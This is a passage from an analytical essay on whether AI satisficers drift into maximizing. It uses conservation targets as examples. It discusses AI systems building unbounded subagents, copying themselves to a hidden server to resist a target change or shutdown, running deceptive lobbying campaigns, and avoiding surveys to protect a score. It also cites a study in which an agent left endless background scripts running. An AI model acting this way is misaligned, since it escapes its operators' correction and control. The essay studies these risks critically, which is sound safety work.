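A land system could face the same problem. Suppose it needs an expected share of 30 per cent, and a coming vote has an even chance of leaving the share at 28. If the vote goes well, landowners will offer a deal that brings the share to 30, and a year later a better one that brings it to 32. If the system would accept the first deal, its expected share is 29. To reach an expected share of 30, it has to plan to wait for the second deal, so that the extra 2 points make up for the shortfall if the vote goes badly.

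Sally's difficulty is that she applies her test again after the toss and can't commit beforehand. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start, she would choose to refuse the nine, without having to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. Another commenter replied that it would still be closer to an ordinary satisficer, because its usual tie-breaker would decide whenever several strategies passed. If Sally's level were 8.5, for example, she could take the nine. Even with a level of nine, a much smaller rewrite would be enough, such as a single rule to refuse the first offer. The example shows that a satisficer can have a reason to change itself, but the change doesn't have to be general.

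A design is reflectively consistent if a system with it would approve of keeping it, and reflectively stable if the system would not approve of replacing it with a different kind of design. Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* says it is not consistent either, because a satisficer sometimes prefers to become a maximizer. Sally's case supports the second view, at least for satisficers that judge one move at a time.

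### When the argument weakens

Sally's reason to switch disappears if her score stops rising at nine. The ten paperclips then count as nine, so waiting for them also gives an expected score of 8.5. Several commenters preferred this capped score, but Armstrong replied that a system trying to raise that score as far as possible is already a maximizer. He and one commenter eventually agreed that their dispute was about the word "satisficer".

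A designer could combine the two ideas by having the system accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching the 30 per cent target. This system would never need surplus land in one outcome to offset a shortfall in another. But it may still build a maximizer, because a maximizer that reaches the target 99.999 per cent of the time also meets the 95 per cent threshold.

Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to switch to maximizing. They are right, so the danger depends on how hard the target is to meet. If ordinary conservation plans give an expected share of 31 per cent, which meets the target, the land system can choose one of them. If the best of them gives only 27, the system has to keep looking, and every plan that meets the target might involve a maximizer. A designer who sets an ambitious target to get good results may therefore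 leave the system with only extreme plans to choose from.

A system that is above the level today may fall below it next year, so a designer might add a rule that the system must never let its expected score fall below the level. According to a reply in the thread, such a system would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the level, because an expectation can't fall if no new information arrives. A land system with this rule might cancel its satellite surveys.

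### Agents that do not become maximizers

If a satisficer's score falls when there is too much of something, it has a reason not to build a maximizer of that thing. Armstrong developed this idea in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), where agents maximize f(E[U]). Here E[U] is the expected value of a utility U, and f rises in some places and falls in others. An ordinary satisficer also fits this formula, with an f that jumps from zero to one at the level it counts as enough and stays there. Because that f never falls, a plan with a higher E[U] is always at least as acceptable, so the satisficer can become a maximizer.

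In Armstrong's example, three actions set U to 0, 5 and 10, and f is one if E[U] lies between 4 and 6 and zero otherwise. Chance removes one action, and the agent chooses between the other two, having decided in advance what it would choose from each possible pair. A maximizer of U would choose 5 over 0 and 10 over either, for an average of 8.3. Every other consistent ranking of the actions gives an average of 1.7, 3.3 or 6.7, so none falls within the range. Only two fixed policies average 5, and both have circular preferences. One of them chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No maximizer has circular preferences, so if the agent became one, f would be zero.

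The agent can avoid the circle by waiting to see which action chance removes. It then takes the action worth 5 if it is available, and otherwise picks at random between the actions worth 0 and 10. But this works only because the value of one action falls inside the range. With actions worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent would want to rewrite itself before chance removes one, although not into a maximizer. One commenter on the post calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn quickly into something else.

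The upper limit doesn't rule out extreme plans either. A land system that needs an expected share between 29 and 31 per cent could build a maximizer that would conserve 60 per cent, then toss a coin to decide whether to turn it on. If no land is conserved when the maximizer stays off, the expected share is 30 per cent. Armstrong acknowledged that his agents could mix an extreme policy with an inefficient one in this way. A commenter suggested also limiting the variance, which would exclude the coin toss because its outcomes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The system could still build a maximizer designed to keep the share between 29 and 31 per cent, which would seek control over the result instead of more land.

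### Subordinates that keep working

A satisficer can hire or build a subordinate without changing its own code. Tim Tyler, a commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, thought this was the real problem, because a simple way to reach a target level is often to build a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can, and the minion may keep going after the satisficer's target is met. The subordinate need not be a maximizer either. Another commenter mentioned a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which would be dangerous even if it weren't searching for the best plan for anything.

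The subordinate keeps going after the satisficer has reached its target because the subordinate's goal doesn't depend on that target. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong observes that turning off the original AI achieves little if its subordinates are still working, and that even an AI whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to shut them down too. Delegation also gets around limits on resources. An AI told to reach a goal within a fixed amount of computing can use some of that computing to create another AI with the same goal and no such limit.

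A ban on subordinates requires a definition of one, and Armstrong doubts that anyone has a good definition. A company, an employee or a thousand scattered pieces of code could all serve as subordinates. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he adds that any flaw in the definition would encourage the AI to build something just outside it. A land system that pays a charity to lobby for parks has delegated work, but a ban that covered the charity would also forbid most ordinary conservation work. Armstrong sees more promise in limiting the AI's influence on the world, since this restricts subordinates without anyone having to identify them.

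Tyler is more optimistic in *Stopping Superintelligence* and proposes that the AI count any machines it builds as parts of itself, to be switched off with it, and that it keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop. Before shutdown, the AI would enter a quiet period in which its score depended on not doing its earlier work. This would give it a reason to make sure in advance that its subordinates could be stopped.

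Tyler's proposals would work well for subordinates that the AI has listed, but less well if the AI can improve its score by leaving one off the list. In that case, Armstrong's problem of definition returns. Tyler also points out that an AI that cares about the world after its own shutdown has a reason to leave subordinates behind to manage that world, while an AI that doesn't care has no reason to prevent whatever they do then. The land target's deadline creates the second problem, because a system scored only on the end of 2030 has no reason to stop a land-buying programme from continuing into 2031.

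Some evidence suggests that current AI agents leave processes running. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, persistent memory and wide control over their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to provoke failures for two weeks. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to check for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to keep a timestamp up to date in a file and watch for the file going stale. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

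The difference may have arisen because only the first request contained a stopping condition, though each request was tried only once. The case shows that an agent can treat a task as finished while the processes it started continue, and that it can recognize the problem without acting on it. It does not show an agent building a stronger optimizer than itself, because the scripts were simple loops.

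### Byrnes and Pihlakas on the lazy AI

Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, recommends building AI systems that pursue goals the way the body regulates temperature or hunger. Such a system has many goals, each with a target range that has an upper and a lower limit, and it rests when all of them are in range.

The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI that optimizes mildly may create one that optimizes strongly. He imagined an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but which is also "lazy", in that it mildly dislikes every thought and action. Building a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty would be too much work for it. But it could rent a server and copy its own code there without the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of meeting the goal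 from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent and beyond. Byrnes compared this to someone in debt who can't concentrate well enough for a desk job and decides to take a stimulant. He thought that giving the AI several goals would not help, since it could attend to the others while the copy built the fortress.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and presented homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safety. He had three main objections to the example: making the copy takes resources, the original AI is responsible for what the copy does, and a well-designed AI has other goals that restrain it.

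Whether the AI would make the copy depends on whose work its score counts. Suppose success adds 1000 to the score and each hour of the AI's own work subtracts 1. A fortress would take 500 hours to build and raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, which adds 0.9 to the expected score, so the AI would not build it. Making a copy to build the fortress takes half an hour, which subtracts only 0.5 because the copy's 500 hours don't count, so the AI would make the copy. If the score also counted the copy's hours, the total deduction would be 500.5 and the AI would refuse. Pihlakas's reply therefore needs a penalty that includes work done by subordinates, and a designer who wants to impose one has to be able to tell what a subordinate is.

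The AI may also doubt that the copy would pursue the original's goal. Salib (2023) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that AI smarter than humans threatens humans, so most AIs would have good reasons not to improve themselves. Gans reaches a similar result with an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Under certain designs for self-improvement, an AI designed to make paperclips may hold back from developing more powerful capabilities because it could not control them. This risk also restrains a satisficer. Suppose a satisficer needs a 95 per cent chance of success, and a faithful maximizer would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time while an unfaithful one would always fail. The satisficer can accept the maximizer only if it is at least 95.5 per cent sure that the maximizer is faithful.

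Byrnes's copy avoids much of this problem because it starts with the original's goals and loses only the laziness. Such a copy would be easier to make if the laziness came from a sentence in the AI's instructions, since the AI could leave that sentence out of the copy's instructions. If training has instead spread the laziness across billions of numerical weights, an exact copy would be just as lazy, and removing the laziness might require further training that changes other things too.

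*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that trained laziness would not last in a superintelligence. It compares the AI to a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. It argues that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. Nobody has built such a system, and the supplement offers no experiment to test the prediction.

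The second ground, that the original answers for the copy, holds only if someone can trace the copy's actions back to the original. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between AI agents, would record every link in a chain of delegation, so that an agent's record reflected its choice of subordinates as well as its own work. A copy on a secretly rented server would have no such record. The penalty also has to matter to the original. An AI that wants only 100 paperclips in a bin loses nothing it cares about if a court finds it liable, unless the court can take the paperclips or shut the AI down before it has made them. Pihlakas's AI might care more, since he suggests giving it goals such as being agreeable and not harming the people who operate it.

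The AI's other goals are the most convincing part of his reply, but only some of them help. A goal about the state of the world still restrains the AI when a copy does the work, while a goal that only competes for the AI's time, such as Byrnes's example of eating lunch, does not. If the AI wants the river beside the bin to stay clean and the fortress would pollute it, the AI loses just as much whoever builds the fortress, so it has a reason to give the copy the same concern for the river or not to make the copy. This works only as far as the AI can foresee the damage and its goals include the thing at risk. For example, if nobody gave the AI a goal about the neighbours, neither it nor the copy has a reason to avoid harming them.

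A later comment in the thread supported Pihlakas's design for AI that has roughly human intelligence and speed and cannot make large numbers of copies of itself. Owners of such a system can reasonably expect to find its subordinates and hold the original system to account.

### A restoration programme that someone has to stop

Suppose a region has 100,000 hectares of degraded wetland, and a ministry puts an AI system in charge of the region's share of Target 2, which is to have at least 30,000 hectares under effective restoration by the end of 2030. The system accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. It commissions an automated programme to choose sites, sign contracts with landowners and order the work, and instructs it to restore as many hectares as its money allows. Following this short instruction is very likely to meet the target, so the plan passes.

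The programme starts with 6,000 hectares already under restoration. It adds 1,000 a month at $2,000 each, so it reaches 30,000 after two years, at a cost of $48 million. The ministry has given it access to $90 million. Where it ends depends on the terms of the commission:

| Terms | Where the programme ends |
|---|---|
| No stopping rule, $90 million | 51,000 hectares |
| No stopping rule, $48 million | 30,000 hectares if costs are as forecast, 25,200 if they are 25 per cent higher, 38,000 if they are 25 per cent lower |
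| Stop when a survey confirms 30,000, with results six months late | 36,000 hectares |
| Stop signing contracts at 33,000 | 33,000 hectares, of which 30,360 succeed if 8 per cent fail |

A budget stops the programme once it has spent a set amount, whether or not it has met the target. The budget has to limit total spending, because if it limits only the account balance, the programme can sell carbon credits from the restored wetland and use the income to keep expanding.

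A stopping rule based on surveys overshoots by the monthly rate multiplied by the delay, which here is 6,000 hectares. Counting contracts avoids the delay but needs an allowance for sites that fail. Restored wetland may need years of care, so the rule should end the programme's power to sign new contracts but not its duty to look after existing sites.

Reports help only if they reach someone with a reason to act and the power to do it. The system that commissioned the programme has no reason to act, because the plan passed its test at the start and extra hectares do not lower its score. The reports should therefore go to an official who can suspend new contracts. Without a stopping rule, the programme could add up to about 1,000 extra hectares before the official could respond if reports were monthly, and up to about 12,000 if they were yearly.

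Officials can miss reports, so it is safer if the programme's authority expires unless someone renews it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a person who lets an AI agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission lapses automatically. If the wetland programme's power to sign contracts lapsed after 30 months, the programme could reach at most 36,000 hectares even with a broken counter.

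The programme may also delegate. Suppose it needs another 24,000 hectares and hires three contractors, asking each for 12,000 in case one fails. If all three succeed, the region ends up with 42,000 hectares, even though every contractor did exactly what it agreed to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent remain accountable for its subcontractors' work and pass on only the permissions each subtask needs. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds limits on how many times authority can be passed on, and an option to require approval from several parties. In this example, the contractors' limits must also add up to no more than the programme's own, because each permission was reasonable separately but together they exceeded the programme's limit.

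The ministry has to write these terms into the system's acceptance test because the system has no reason of its own to choose them. A satisficer can at least accept them. If the programme has a 99 per cent chance of success without a stopping rule and a 96 per cent chance with one, a maximizer would leave the rule out, while a satisficer that needs only 95 per cent could include it. If the ministry raised the required level to 98 per cent, only the programme without the rule would pass.

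## Holding a target over time and resisting its reversal

A landowner can drain a restored wetland the year after it counted towards a target. Whether the system that restored it would try to prevent this depends on when the target must hold, which the instruction "conserve 30 per cent" does not specify. Let x(t) be the conserved share of the world's land at time t, in per cent, and let T be the end of 2030.

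| Instruction | Formal statement | What the system needs after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the level once | x(t) ≥ 30 for at least one t up to T | Nothing |
| Be at the level on a given date | x(T) ≥ 30 | Nothing |
| Stay at the level for n years from then on | x(t) ≥ 30 for every t from T to T + n | No shortfall at any time |

A system told to reach the target once could persuade governments to ban clearing and mining on a third of the world's land for a single day in 2028. The protected share could fall back to 17 per cent the next day without affecting the system's score.

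The dated instruction requires the land to stay conserved only until the last day of 2030. Suppose the system can rent a forest until January 2031 for 10 or buy it for 60. A cost minimizer would rent. Owners who would never sell might also agree to rent out their land, so even a system that ignored cost could prefer renting.

The continuing instruction gives the system a reason to buy the forest, set money aside for rangers and make sure that nearby villages earn more from the park than from clearing it. It also gives the system a stake in every later election, budget and court case that could end the park.

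The Convention on Biological Diversity's framework sets a deadline for its targets. Under Target 3, land should be conserved "by 2030", and the actions in all 23 targets should be "completed by 2030". The usual definition of a protected area does include long-term conservation, according to PADDDtracker, an online database of cuts to protected areas. That should disqualify a forest rented until January 2031, but the definition doesn't specify how many years are required, so a system could look for the shortest lease that assessors would accept.

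### How the risk of reversal adds up

Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance r that the share falls below 30 per cent, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of n unbroken years is

P(no reversal in n years) = (1 − r)ⁿ

| Years to hold the target | Chance of success if r is 1 per cent | Highest r that gives a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 20 | 82 per cent | 0.26 per cent |
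| 100 | 37 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 per cent | 0.005 per cent |

A 1 per cent yearly risk of losing the target is about 20 times too high for a system that must be 95 per cent sure of holding it for a century.

Suppose, for illustration, that parliaments repealing parks account for 0.60 points of the 1 per cent annual risk, money running out for 0.25, and fire and disease for 0.09. The remaining 0.06 is the chance that the system's own operators give it a different task and the parks then fail. To reach 95 per cent over 20 years, the system would have to make repeal less likely, because that risk alone exceeds the permitted 0.26 points. Over 100 years, the permitted risk is only 0.05 points, so even if the system eliminated every other risk, it would have to make its operators less likely to redirect it.

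Longer horizons also change which measures are worth taking. Reducing r from 1 to 0.9 per cent adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of holding the target for 20 years and 3.9 points for 100 years. Over 1,000 years it adds less than a hundredth of a point, while reducing r to 0.01 per cent would raise that chance to 90 per cent. A system with a very long horizon therefore gains far more from nearly complete control than from modest improvements. If the instruction is to hold the target forever, any constant risk makes eventual failure certain, so a plan can succeed only if the risk keeps shrinking. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and halved each year after, the target would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever.

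A system also needs a larger margin to hold a target for longer. If its yearly errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it must aim 2.5 points above the target to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it in a single year. To have the same chance of meeting it in every one of 20 years, it must aim 4.2 points above the target if the errors are independent, but less if they tend to persist.

A fixed yearly risk is a crude assumption. A park that has survived for 50 years may have become popular enough to be safer than a new one, and one hostile government may cancel many parks at once. The system's incentive to prevent reversals also depends on whether the target requires an unbroken century. Suppose a reversal happens about once a century and takes two years to repair. The target is then met in about 98 per cent of all years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.05 per cent would raise that figure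 by only about two points, to 99.9 per cent, but would raise the chance of an unbroken century from 37 to 95 per cent. The system therefore has much less reason to fight for control if its designer scores the proportion of years in which the target is met. This is a poor way to score a species target, however, because nobody can restore an extinct species in two years.

### Protected areas that governments reduced or abolished

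Conservationists have good reasons to want results that last. Governments can downgrade a protected area by loosening its rules, downsize it by moving its boundary, or degazette it by ending its legal protection. According to PADDDtracker, 74 countries made more than 4,400 such changes between 1892 and 2020, across an area nearly the size of India. Industrial-scale extraction and development, including mining, oil, large farms and infrastructure, account for 61 per cent of them. Governments made 77 per cent of the changes from 2000 onwards, although more parks and better records may partly explain this.

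In 2017 the United States government cut Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85 per cent, opening land to mining exploration. In 2010 the governor of the Brazilian state of Rondônia abolished ten conservation units and reduced or weakened four others to make way for a hydroelectric dam. The Democratic Republic of the Congo granted an oil concession overlapping Virunga National Park in 2006. Exploration stopped in 2014, but a 2015 law allows it in all the country's protected areas.

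*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019) reports that, up to 2018, governments had removed 519,857 square kilometres from protection and loosened the rules on another 1,659,972. About three quarters of the affected area therefore stayed inside a protected area. A system that measured the conserved share by legal boundaries would have had no reason to prevent the rules there from being loosened.

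The recorded losses are also small relative to the global total. Even if governments had ended protection on all 519,857 square kilometres between 2000 and 2018, the loss would have averaged about 27,000 square kilometres a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of the land protected by the end of 2022. The true rate could be higher, because less land was protected in the earlier years and some changes probably went unrecorded. But scattered cuts of this size matter far more to a valley that loses its park than to a world total with a margin of a few percentage points. The record strongly supports durable protection of particular places, but it gives little reason to let an AI system defend the 30 per cent figure at any cost.

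Parks can also fail without any change in the law. In *Does Conservation Last?*, Pienkowski describes visiting Ugandan forests that communities had formal agreements to help manage. Many residents did not know about the agreements or did not realize they were still active. The Mongabay commentary *When abandoned conservation projects are counted as progress, what are we protecting?* (2025) cites research on nine large community conservation programmes in Africa, which found that about a third of the participating groups had stopped. *Conservation abandonment is a policy blind spot*, by Pienkowski, Clark and colleagues, calls abandonment a major and uncounted reason results fall short of policy ambitions.

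Some projects do last. Pienkowski describes a programme in Belize that helps farmers grow cacao under shade trees, which protects the forest. It was still running nearly 15 years after he worked there, partly because the farmers benefited. An AI system that arranged something similar would reduce the risk of reversal without taking away anyone's choice.

Not every reversal is a loss. Pienkowski thinks that projects that are hopelessly ineffective or violate people's rights should probably end, and that some projects end because the threat has gone. *Protected Area Downgrading, Downsizing and Degazettement (PADDD) in the UK* gives the example of the US National Park Service allowing Native Americans to collect traditional medicines in parks. This was formally a downgrade, so a system scored on the strictness of park rules would have opposed it.

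### Legal duties not to let nature deteriorate

The European Union's Nature Restoration Regulation, which entered into force in August 2024, combines dated and continuing targets. Cities must have no net loss of green space by the end of 2030 compared with 2024. After that, green space must show a rising trend, measured every six years, until it reaches a "satisfactory level". For many natural habitats, once an area reaches good condition, governments must take measures aimed at preventing significant deterioration. The European Commission's *EU countries submit draft plans on restoring nature* (2026) reports that member states have submitted draft plans for meeting the regulation's targets up to 2030.

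Hildt (2025), in *Restore Now, Destroy Later?*, a legal analysis for the campaign group ClientEarth, distinguishes such duties by what counts as a breach:

- Under a duty of result, a government complies only if it achieves the outcome. Hildt puts one duty in the EU's older Habitats Directive in this class, and says that even a likelihood of deterioration could breach it.
- Under a duty to take measures, a government complies if it puts suitable protection in place, even if the site then deteriorates. The duty to keep restored habitats in good condition is of this kind, although deterioration shifts the burden of proof to the government.
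- Under a duty of effort, a government only has to show that it tried to take suitable measures. This applies to habitats that it has not yet restored.

The same choice matters for an AI system. If the system fails whenever a marsh dries out, it has a reason to control anything that could dry the marsh, including a future parliament. If it only has to maintain the sluices and pay the wardens, a parliament's decision to drain the marsh does not count as its failure. The weaker duty could let a system do the minimum and call it suitable, so someone else has to judge the measures.

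Outside the EU's Natura 2000 network of protected sites, the regulation also excuses deterioration caused by a natural disaster, an unavoidable effect of climate change, or a project of overriding public interest with no less damaging alternative. Renewable energy projects generally count as being in the overriding public interest. A system scored with the same exceptions would gain nothing by blocking an approved wind farm, but it would gain from having an avoidable loss classified as an effect of climate change.

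These duties can change. On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 367 to 268 for a position on faster environmental assessments, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The text also asks the Commission to propose revising the Habitats Directive and the parallel directive on birds after a review. Parliament still has to negotiate the final text with the Council, which represents the member governments. The vote would have mattered to a system told to keep European habitats in good condition.

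### When lasting protection becomes entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a result hard for others to reverse or revise, and it comes in degrees. Almost any useful conservation measure involves some of it, since a park that anyone could quickly cancel would protect very little. Whether entrenchment is legitimate or takes a choice away from the people entitled to make it depends on who authorized it and whether people with authority over the matter can still revise it.

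| Case | Who authorized it | Who can still revise it |
|---|---|---|
| A trust fund that pays park rangers | Donors, using their own money | Trustees within the fund's terms, and in some cases courts |
| A constitutional guarantee for parks | Voters or their representatives, by a special procedure | Later voters or representatives, usually with a larger majority |
| A lobbying campaign against a repeal | The people who pay for it | Lawmakers, by an ordinary vote |
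| An AI system that resists a change to its own target | Nobody with authority over the target | Nobody, if the resistance works |

The trust fund is the easiest case as long as it only spends its money, because this makes closing a park less tempting but leaves the decision with the government. If the fund also bought the country's debt and threatened to demand repayment whenever parliament debated closing a park, the donors would be using their money to control a decision that was not theirs.

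A constitutional guarantee restricts people more than a trust fund does, yet it is easier to defend, because the public adopted it by a known procedure and can repeal it by another. The hard part is deciding how large a majority repeal should require. If 55 per cent of voters could adopt a guarantee that only 95 per cent could repeal, today's majority would be taking a choice away from nearly every later majority. The framework's principle of intergenerational equity, under which people should not compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs, favours lasting protection. But the principle also calls for younger generations to take part in decisions, so some decisions must be left open to them.

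Lobbying to protect parks is clearly acceptable when a charity publishes its case under its own name and lawmakers remain free to ignore it. A very capable AI system could run ten thousand campaigns at once, each written for one voter and made to look as if it came from a neighbour. Lawmakers could still formally repeal the parks' protection, but the system would have shaped what they and their voters believed by deceiving them. A formal right to revise the target is therefore not enough if the people who hold it depend on the system for their information.

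The last row covers a system that copies itself to a hidden server when it learns that its operators plan to change its target from 30 per cent to 25. This takes away the means of correcting every other mistake, including a badly worded target. Resistance can also protect the operators' choice, as when a logging company steals an operator's password and orders the system to cancel the parks, and the system refuses. The system needs a reliable way to tell who has authority, but it should not be the judge of whether an authorized change is wise. Even an operator's instruction to hold the target "whatever anyone says" would only partly settle whether the system may resist a change, because an operator cannot give away choices that belong to a parliament or to the people who live on the land.

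### The framework's provision for review

The countries that set the 30 per cent target adopted its framework as a strategic plan for 2022 to 2030, not as a permanent settlement, and agreed that later conferences would add recommendations in response to reviews. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* requires national reports in 2026 and 2029 and global reviews at the treaty's 17th and 19th conferences. Each country decides for itself how to revise its national plan, "as needed, without interrupting implementation".

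The first global review took place at the 17th conference in Yerevan, in October 2026. It found the world off track and urged countries to act faster, as Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports. The conference kept the targets. Its response, the Yerevan Pathway, focuses on meeting them and broadening the coverage of national targets, according to Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026).

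A revision need not conflict with a system's target. When the parties raised the land target from 17 to 30 per cent in 2022, a system told to stay above 17 would have had no reason to resist, unless it predicted that the higher number would provoke a backlash. But suppose that in 2032 the parties decide that protecting 25 per cent of the world's land, chosen for its threatened species, would do more good than protecting 30 per cent chosen for its low price. Under the one-or-zero score, a system told to stay at 30 would get zero for this improvement. It would have as much reason to stop the conservationists who proposed the change as to stop a mining company. Anyone who gives a system a continuing target therefore has to specify whether the target is 30 per cent or whatever figure the parties have most recently agreed.

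### Avoiding information after success

A rule that a system must never expect to fall below its target level can lead it to stop observing or switch itself off, which defeats the rule's purpose. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* reported trying and failing to design an agent that would keep meeting its target level.

Suppose a system's score depends on whether the conserved share is at least 30 per cent in 2050. The system is 96 per cent sure of success and must never let that figure fall below 95. It can pay for a survey of its parks. There is a 90 per cent chance that the survey finds them in good order, which would raise its confidence to 99 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it finds widespread illegal clearing, which would lower it to 69. The average of the two results is

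0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 69 = 96

A reasoner who knew that a survey would raise its confidence on average should already be more confident. Any survey that could raise its confidence could therefore also lower it, and in this example a result that lowered it would break the rule.

The survey would still be useful, because if it found clearing, the system could send rangers and raise the chance of success from 69 to 90 per cent. Surveying would increase the overall chance of success from 96 to 98.1 per cent. A maximizer would carry out the survey, but the system with the rule would cancel it, because if the survey found clearing, the system's confidence would be below 95 per cent even after it sent rangers.

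Not looking does not work under every wording of the rule. If the rule concerns the current share of land, and the system knows that the risk of reversal is 1 per cent a year, its confidence falls from 99 to 94 per cent after five years without a survey, and it then has to look. A more direct remedy is to have independent assessors measure the land and score what they find, so that the system gains nothing by not knowing.

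Designers can also make monitoring a requirement separate from success. The EU regulation does this for marine habitats by requiring governments to know the condition of at least half the area of most listed habitat types by 2030 and of all of it by 2040, whether that condition is good or bad. Human organizations need such rules too, because an agency that never checks on its old projects can keep counting the Ugandan agreements as conservation.

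### Deadlines and targets that can change

The motive to entrench a target comes from caring about it far into the future, so one response is to give the system only short tasks. Suppose people set a new target every five years and require a 95 per cent chance of success each time. The system can then tolerate a yearly reversal risk of about 1 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent if the same requirement covered a century. The chance of getting through 20 such periods without a failure is only 36 per cent, but after each period people can repair the damage and renew the protection, or decide that they want something else.

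A deadline works only if the system is indifferent to later periods. If it expects to receive the next task and cares about its total score over all of them, it has a continuing target again. A deadline also lets the system meet the target with rented forest that may not last after it is counted. Designers could count land in 2030 only if it has funding and legal protection for another 20 years, which would reward lasting arrangements without giving the system a reason to defend them in 2040. Before the deadline, the system still has a reason to prevent any change that would take effect in time to count.

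Another response is to build the system to expect that its target will change. Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that such a system has little reason to plan indefinitely, because long-term plans for a target that may change are often wasted. Once all its goals are within their target ranges, it also has no strong reason to prevent people from setting new ones.

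A system can expect its target to change and still prefer that it stay the same. Its preference depends on which target it will be scored on later. If it will still be scored on the old target, it does worse whenever a revision diverts effort from that target, so it has a reason to resist the revision. If it will be scored on whatever target is current, it does better when people choose an easy one. In the second case, suppose the target is to hold 30 per cent of the land, and the system has a 99 per cent chance of holding 20 per cent, a 90 per cent chance of holding 30 and a 50 per cent chance of holding 40. It would gain by persuading its operators to lower the target to 20 per cent and lose if they raised it to 40.

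Pihlakas acknowledges this difficulty, saying that the system should accept new targets without resistance and should not bring about the changes itself, but that the details still need working out and testing. He also grants that some supporting goals, such as building guarantees against future risks, may have no upper limit even when the main goals do. A land system that sought no more than 30 per cent could keep enlarging its reserve fund for as long as it could identify another way to lose a park. Pihlakas proposes making each further guarantee worth less than the last, so that the system's other goals eventually take priority.

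## Meeting 23 targets at once

A land system that keeps adding to its reserve fund or its parks takes money and land from other uses. The Kunming-Montreal framework also sets targets for some of those uses, so a plan that protects 30 per cent of land by taking over farmland may fall short on food. An AI system responsible for all 23 targets therefore needs a way to compare plans that do well on some targets and badly on others.

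### One score for many targets

Most of the 23 targets have no number, so suppose a designer has given each one a level. Let xⱼ be the measured quantity for target j and Tⱼ its level. For a floor, the score is the distance from the level as a fraction of the level:

sⱼ = (xⱼ − Tⱼ) / Tⱼ

For a ceiling the sign is reversed. If the world conserves 33 per cent of its land, it scores 0.10 on Target 3. If it raises $150 billion of the $200 billion a year in Target 19, it scores −0.25 there. The joint score is the worst of the separate scores:

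S = min(s₁, s₂, …, s₂₃)

A plan meets every target if and only if S is at least zero. With these two results, S can be no higher than −0.25, and another million square kilometres of parks would not raise that limit.

A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* proposed the same construction for two quantities, to show that an agent with several thresholds is really an agent with one. But several thresholds are not quite equivalent to one when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a plan depends on a coin toss, scoring 0.2 on land and −0.1 on finance with heads, and the reverse with tails. The average score on each target is 0.05, so the plan passes if each average is tested separately. But it always misses one target, so S is always −0.1. Requiring an average S of at least zero rules this plan out, but still lets a very good outcome make up for a bad one. Requiring a high probability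 that S is at least zero avoids both problems.

### When the land runs out

Whether any plan can reach S = 0 depends on the targets and on what the system is able to change. In an invented country with 100 units of land, the demands are:

| Use | Land needed |
|---|---|
| Towns, roads and bare rock | 5 |
| Food at present yields | 56 |
| Conserved land (Target 3) | 30 |
| Restored land outside the parks (Target 2) | 9 |
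| New forest to store carbon (a climate measure under Target 8) | 6 |
| Total | 106 |

The country is six units short, so the targets are not jointly feasible. Several ordinary changes would fix this:

| Change | Total land needed |
|---|---|
| Yields rise by 12 per cent | 100 |
| Food waste falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent of the harvest | 98 |
| Farmers graze animals lightly on 10 conserved units, at 60 per cent of normal output | 100 |
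| All three | 87 |

Once one of these changes makes the targets feasible, a satisficer can accept any plan that meets them all. It has no reason to raise yields by 40 per cent.

If none of the changes is available, no plan passes. A designer could have the system report this and wait. If the system instead keeps searching and carries out the best plan it has found so far, it becomes a maximizer of its worst score, because no score it can reach is high enough to end the search.

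If a system is scored only on complete success and has no chance of meeting all its targets, it also has nothing to lose, so it will accept any risk that gives it some chance. It would try to take control of the country's farms if doing so offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting them all.

The scoring rule also decides who goes short. With six units missing, four plausible rules give four different results:

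| Rule | What happens to the shortage |
|---|---|
| One point if every target is met, otherwise zero | Every plan scores zero, so the rule gives no guidance |
| One point for each target met | The system gives up one target, with no preference about which |
| Maximize the worst score, measured in units of land | Food, parks, restoration and new forest each fall 1.5 units short |
| Maximize the worst score, as a percentage of each level | Each falls about 6 per cent short, including food |

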